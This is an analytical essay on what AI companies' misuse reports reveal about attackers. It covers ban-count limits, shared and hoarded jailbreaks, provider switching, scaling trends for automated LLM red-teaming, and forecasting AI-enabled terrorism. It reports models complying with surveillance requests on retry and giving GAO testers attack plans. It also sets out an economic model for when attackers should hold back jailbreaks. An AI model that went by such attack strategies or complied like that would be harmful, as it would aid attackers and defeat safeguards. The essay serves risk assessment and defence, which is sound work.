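The two findings can both be true. Suppose AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 0% to 10% and an expert's from 20% to 60%. The beginner can now do something previously impossible for them, as Anthropic stresses, but the gap between the two has grown from 20 to 50 percentage points. Anthropic's score gives weight to how much the AI contributed, whereas Talos looked mainly at how well the results worked. Talos's approach is more useful for estimating harm, although its conclusion is a judgement based on about ten case studies.

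The logs are also a biased sample. People who leave their records exposed are careless, so the most careful attackers are probably missing. Someone who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to study, which makes safeguards look weaker than they are. Talos also could not always tell attackers from legitimate security testers. The logs therefore cannot provide an attack success rate.

### OpenAI and Google

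OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. OpenAI said that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Its February 2026 report of the same title adds that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models at different stages.

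Many of OpenAI's recent cases are covert attempts to influence public opinion. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an elaborate operation built around a self-styled group of experts in Israel. The operation seems to have reached only small audiences. An operation in Latin America was much more successful. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. The rating appears to come from the Breakout Scale, which grades an operation's reach from 1 to 6 and is also used by Anthropic.

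The operators of the Latin American campaign mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. The campaign would probably have done nearly as well without AI. The appearance of a serious operation in a misuse report is therefore not evidence that AI helped it much.

Google draws on more sources than a company that studies only its own accounts. The May edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) used evidence from the use of its Gemini models, other research, and Mandiant, its security business, whose investigations of break-ins can uncover attackers who used another company's model. That month, *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reported the first time Google had found criminals attacking a previously unknown software flaw with a tool that it believes AI helped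 develop.

Google's later reports are closer to Anthropic's position than to OpenAI's 2025 statement. Townsend (2026) covered the September edition in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, and in November Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) described a shift towards attacks that AI carries out on its own. Agents improved a great deal in that year, so OpenAI's statement may have been right at the time and out of date a year later.

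### Why bans do not reveal how many attackers there are

The 832 accounts could represent more or fewer than 832 attackers. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two linked Iranian units, while a single reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. When attackers use stolen access, their activity appears under the legitimate customer's name.

A more serious problem is the lack of a denominator. The number of bans is

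bans = number of attackers × chance of detection.

Suppose a company bans 300 novices and 30 experts. If it catches everybody, novices outnumber experts ten to one, but if it catches 60% of novices and 5% of experts, there are 500 novices and 600 experts. We can't tell from the bans alone which is true.

Outside tips could help a company estimate what share of attackers it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. If a company has banned 200 attackers and a partner independently identifies 50, of whom 20 were already banned, then the company has caught about 40% of attackers, and there are about 500 in total. The estimated total would be too low if the same careless people were easy for both to find, as seems likely. Companies could still publish the overlap without revealing anything about individual users.

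In one systematic search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The count is more informative than five alarming biology cases alone because it includes harmless work, but it covers only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions.

Companies are also judging their own safeguards. They can report only the misuse they noticed, which they have usually stopped by the time they publish. Anthropic does admit failures. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied when the user tried again, and in another it complied over many sessions.

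In the same report, only one case, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is limited reassurance, because Fable was on general release for only about two of the nine months covered and the public had no access to Mythos. The lack of other cases may reflect strong safeguards, limited availability or misuse that nobody detected.

Company records also miss most use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. The Malian surveillance system ran on local copies of such models. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's design work with Claude, but the system kept running. If better safeguards push attackers towards open models, a company could ban fewer accounts while total misuse stays the same.

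### Planning for more than unskilled attackers

These records are much better evidence that a kind of attacker exists than of how common it is. They include state hacking groups, weapons engineers and criminals who can break into a company within hours, as well as hobbyists who share jailbreaks. The existence of skilled attackers is enough to reject a threat model that contains only unskilled ones, so a safety case for novices alone, such as the one by Clymer and colleagues, is insufficient.

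Assumptions about beginners also need updating. The beginners whom Hughes and colleagues studied on criminal forums got little from AI, but a beginner can now download attack software that directs a model through each step. Money may also matter less. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access, so someone else would have paid the fees that FAR.AI counted as the price of a jailbreak. Talos's cases suggest that beginners still get poor results, so a developer should raise its estimate of their chance of success, but not to the level of an expert's.

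The number of skilled attackers a company has banned is only a minimum for the number using its models. A company that has banned none should not put zero into its calculation. If it has a 5% chance of catching each skilled attacker and ten are using its models, there is about a 60% chance it has caught none.

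## Attackers who share, switch and wait, 2025 to 2026

Ban records and chat logs show how people behaved with particular models and safeguards. The main objection to planning around these records is that attackers would behave differently if either changed. A developer wants to know the expected harm per attacker, E(S), under the next safeguard, but researchers can observe attackers only under today's. Reusing the old figures assumes that the same people will use the same methods, and that no other company's model is useful to them.

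Creo and colleagues found that the complexity of users' messages stayed stable, which is some evidence that attackers adapt little. But many of the forum members Hughes and colleagues studied had moved to models they could run themselves. People who do that no longer appear in a chatbot's logs, so the logs can look stable because the people who adapted have left. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on new models, even though developers train those models to resist earlier attacks.

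### One expert's jailbreak, a thousand users

An attacker who shares a jailbreak can raise every other attacker's chances of success. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) address the concern that people without expertise could benefit from the many jailbreaks already in circulation. They study software that learns by trial which known jailbreak works best, so a novice would not need to know which jailbreak suits which model.

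Sharing jailbreaks can reverse the ranking of the two invented safeguards compared earlier, which each faced 990 casual attackers and 10 experts. All 10 experts got past safeguard A, and 5 got past safeguard B. Suppose each successful expert has a 5% chance of publishing a jailbreak that works for everyone. If n experts succeed, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
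|---|---|---|
| Successes without sharing | 19.9 | 203 |
| Chance that somebody publishes a jailbreak | 40% | 23% |
| Expected successes if everyone can then use it | 413 | 383 |
| Expected successes if a patch limits it to a tenth of the remaining attackers | 59 | 221 |

Without a patch, A allows more successes than B even if an expert's success counts the same as anyone else's. But publishing a jailbreak alerts the developer. With these numbers, A remains better unless at least 86% of the remaining attackers can use the jailbreak before the developer patches it.

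Developers have not always patched jailbreaks quickly. Shen and colleagues found a highly effective public one that had been online for over 240 days. Attackers can also share jailbreaks within a closed group, as some Discord users did. Fewer people benefit, but the developer is less likely to find out.

### Moving to a weaker provider

An attacker refused by one model can try another. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists could "shop around" for a model that will help, and the jailbreak prices they measured differ enough between companies to make this worthwhile. Attackers may not need to try many models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet.

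If attackers can switch freely, their chance of success is

p = the maximum of p₀, p₁(S₁), p₂(S₂), …, pₖ(Sₖ),

where p₀ is the chance without AI and pⱼ(Sⱼ) is the chance with company j's model and safeguards. Each company controls only one of these terms.

Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 2% without AI, 6% with a poorly guarded model and 10% with a more capable one. If the developer of the more capable model blocks every jailbreak, it will see misuse of its model fall to zero. But attackers who switch to the poorly guarded model still have a 6% chance, so half of the original uplift of 8 percentage points remains.

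Switching is harder if a jailbreak works on only one model. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make payments that the agents' rules did not permit, and ran every attack against 14 models. In the three levels of the test that best measure attack quality, 83 of 2,809 attacks beat at least one model. Of those, 71 beat only one or two models, and none beat more than five.

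*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a public prompt injection contest, attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on many others, while those that beat vulnerable models worked mainly on other vulnerable ones.

Neither test involved users asking for help with weapons or hacking, so they are indirect evidence about misuse. They suggest that an attacker cannot rely on a weak model's jailbreak working on a strong one. This matters little if the attacker is switching from a strong model to a weak one, since finding a new jailbreak for a weak model takes little effort.

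### Automating the attacker's skill

Studies of past attackers also assume that skill will stay scarce, but it may not if software can do the jailbreaking. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate human jailbreakers. The current version covers more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, up from more than 500 in the first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*.

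The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models wouldn't refuse to carry out attacks, then used them to attack 29 targets. The attackers used four known methods that rely on ordinary language and need no access to the target's weights. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers recorded the best method's success rate on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request.

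They measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers and, in most cases, harder targets. What mattered most was the capability gap between the two. If the attacker scores u and the target scores v, both written as fractions, then

gap = ln(u / (1 − u)) − ln(v / (1 − v)).

The logarithms stretch differences near the top and bottom of the scale. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve for each target, and the median curve is

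ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79,

where s is the attack success rate. They used it to forecast how well a human attacker, whom they assumed would score 89.8%, would do against future models. The same curve gives these rates for some hypothetical pairs:

| Attacker | Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 60% | 80% | 8% |
| Better open model | 80% | 80% | 31% |
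| Still better open model | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Human | 89.8% | 80% | 64% |
| Human | 89.8% | 95% | 11% |

The target is the same in the first three rows, yet as open models improve, attacks on it become about eight times as successful. A developer who measured attackers' skill at the time of the first row would badly underestimate the later risk. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing products whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model. In the last two rows, by contrast, people who write jailbreaks by hand are forecast to become less effective as models improve.

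Panfilov and colleagues found that the version of the curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched attack success on leading closed models that they had not used to fit it. But four early Llama models were much harder to break than expected from their scores. The researchers suspect the cause was those models' safety training, which in some cases also made them refuse harmless requests.

Testers at AISI give more credit to such work by developers. Davies says recent gains in robustness came from effort and investment, and that he had not seen evidence that smarter models were the main cause. FAR.AI's leaderboard also suggests this, since all four companies' models were highly capable but only two companies' models resisted its random search.

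Newer contest results are inconclusive. In the prompt-injection contest, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google may have improved the model's capability, its safeguards or both. More than a thousand contestants still succeeded against current models in Gray Swan's contest in November 2026, although some of them may have used AI to write their messages.

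The forecast for humans is the least certain part of the study because it uses a test score as a proxy for jailbreaking skill. Panfilov and colleagues note that a person can discover a trick on one request and apply it to others, which their automated attackers did not do. Small changes in score also matter much more near the top of the scale. An increase from 90% to 95% widens the gap slightly more than one from 60% to 75%, so a few faulty test questions could change the forecast considerably.

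The finding about open models is more useful for planning because it doesn't depend on an assumption about how a human would score. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology than with scores in science and mathematics, so developers who test models for dangerous technical knowledge may overlook those that are good at jailbreaking others.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

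Attackers may also be saving some of their methods for later. The July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that this could lead developers to overestimate their safeguards. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for others to discover and patch. If the jailbreak would also work on a more capable future model, the attacker may gain more by waiting.

The essay's author describes this choice with a simple model. The half-life h is the number of months after which a jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working, and t is the number of months it takes for AI capability to double. After a delay of d months, the jailbreak still works with probability 2^(−d/h). If it does, it is worth 1 + d/t times as much as it is today, so a jailbreak worth $100 now would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting is therefore

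U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t).

The best delay is the one that maximises U. Taking the logarithm of U and setting its derivative to zero gives

−(ln 2)/h + 1/(t + d) = 0,

and so

d = h/ln 2 − t.

The attacker should wait for the jailbreak's average lifetime, h/ln 2, minus one doubling time. If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately.

For t, the author uses 4.3 months, which is how long the evaluator METR found it took for the length of tasks that AI can complete to double. The results then depend on the half-life:

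| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works | Value if it works | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 8.1 | 3.4 |

With a half-life of 12 months, an attacker who waits 13 months will probably lose the jailbreak, but the expected gain is still 1.9 times as large. Waiting is not worthwhile if the half-life is below t × ln 2, or about 3 months.

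The best delay depends much more on a jailbreak's half-life than on the pace of AI progress. If capability doubled every month, the best delay for a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life would rise only from 13.0 to 16.3 months. But the half-life of a secret jailbreak is very uncertain. If it is a week or less, as for most methods shared on criminal forums, attackers do best to use the jailbreak at once. By contrast, the essay mentions an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years.

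Neither figure fits a secret jailbreak very well. Methods shared on forums fail quickly partly because many people use them, whereas an unused jailbreak leaves nothing in a company's logs. But the company may still break it by accident when it retrains a model or replaces a filter.

The result also depends on value growing linearly, an assumption the author says could be wrong in either direction. If value instead doubled each time capability doubled, the expected value would be 2^(d/t − d/h), which grows without limit whenever h is greater than t. An attacker whose jailbreak had a 12-month half-life would then wait forever. The model helps explain why someone might wait, but the 13 months should not be taken as a forecast.

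### Reasons not to wait

The model assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak once. In practice, they might use it quietly today and reuse it later. Let c be the chance that the first use does not lead to the jailbreak's discovery. In the 12-month case, using it both immediately and after 13 months has an expected value of 1 + 1.9c, compared with 1.9 for waiting. Using it twice is better if c is above about 47%. An attacker quietly pursuing one target may meet that condition, but someone planning to attack thousands of people probably would not.

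The model also leaves out some reasons for attackers to hurry. An attacker may be arrested, run out of money or lose interest. A 50% chance of this happening within each 12-month period has the same effect as cutting the jailbreak's half-life from 12 months to 6. The best delay then falls from 13.0 months to 4.4.

Developers can shorten the half-life by monitoring use and updating safeguards often. Attackers then gain less by waiting, and some may attack earlier, when models can do less damage. But updates do not reliably defeat new attacks. *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that the success rate of prompt injection has fallen only slightly, and that attackers given ten tries still succeed about half the time.

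The essay describes it as "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are holding jailbreaks back. It infers this by analogy with governments and criminals who keep software flaws secret, and documents no case. But a lack of strong attacks fits both a large secret stockpile and none. Better evidence would be logs showing that someone discovered a jailbreak months before using it, or several unfamiliar jailbreaks appearing soon after a major model release.

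The author also argues that some people with the skills to build strong jailbreaks may not bother today because current models are too weak for their purposes. They would start when better models made it worthwhile. This seems more plausible than widespread hoarding, because it requires only that skilled people respond to a more useful tool. These people would be missing from today's ban records even if companies caught every attacker.

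### Forecasting a rare attack from common ones

Attacks that kill many people are the hardest to forecast from the behaviour of past users. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, starts from the premise that such an attack has happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack.

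Stephen Casper, a co-author, explained part of the forecast to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A major event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

This prediction relies on attackers preferring whichever capable model is easiest to use, which is probably true of both common and rare attackers. An attack carried out with a well-guarded closed model would count against the prediction. However, people may afterwards judge any model that helped with a massacre to have been poorly safeguarded. The prediction would be easier to test if someone rated each model's safeguards beforehand, as FAR.AI does for some models.

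*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), by another of the Belfer Center authors, describes interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said that they had begun using AI years earlier. The group has used it in combat and in daily operations. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that extremists will exploit everyday AI software as opportunities arise, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

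These observations suggest that the first major attack might use conventional weapons, which the nine predictions do not cover. Juelich reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings. A bombing could easily pass the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about the same priority as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. For conventional threats, studying common attackers may be a better guide than searching for the most extreme misuse.

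They are a much poorer guide to how often a major attack will happen. Almost four years passed between ChatGPT's release and the Belfer Center paper, which still treats the first such attack as a future event. If the rate were constant, four years without an attack would only rule out rates above about three every four years, with 95% confidence. The record is therefore consistent with one attack every five years or one every fifty. A constant rate is also unlikely while models and safeguards are changing so quickly.

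AI could also create attackers who have no equivalent in past records. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by Holden Karnofsky that the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one hardly overlap. Suppose 500 people want to use such a weapon and only one has the skill to make it. If AI gave that skill to 2% of the other 499, there would be about 11 capable attackers instead of one. Counting past attackers would not reveal this increase, because the roughly ten new ones had previously been unable to act.

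In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes a method that does not depend on past cases. The US government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have to state their assumptions about a specific attack, and other experts could then challenge those assumptions. The results would still depend on which attacks somebody thought to include.
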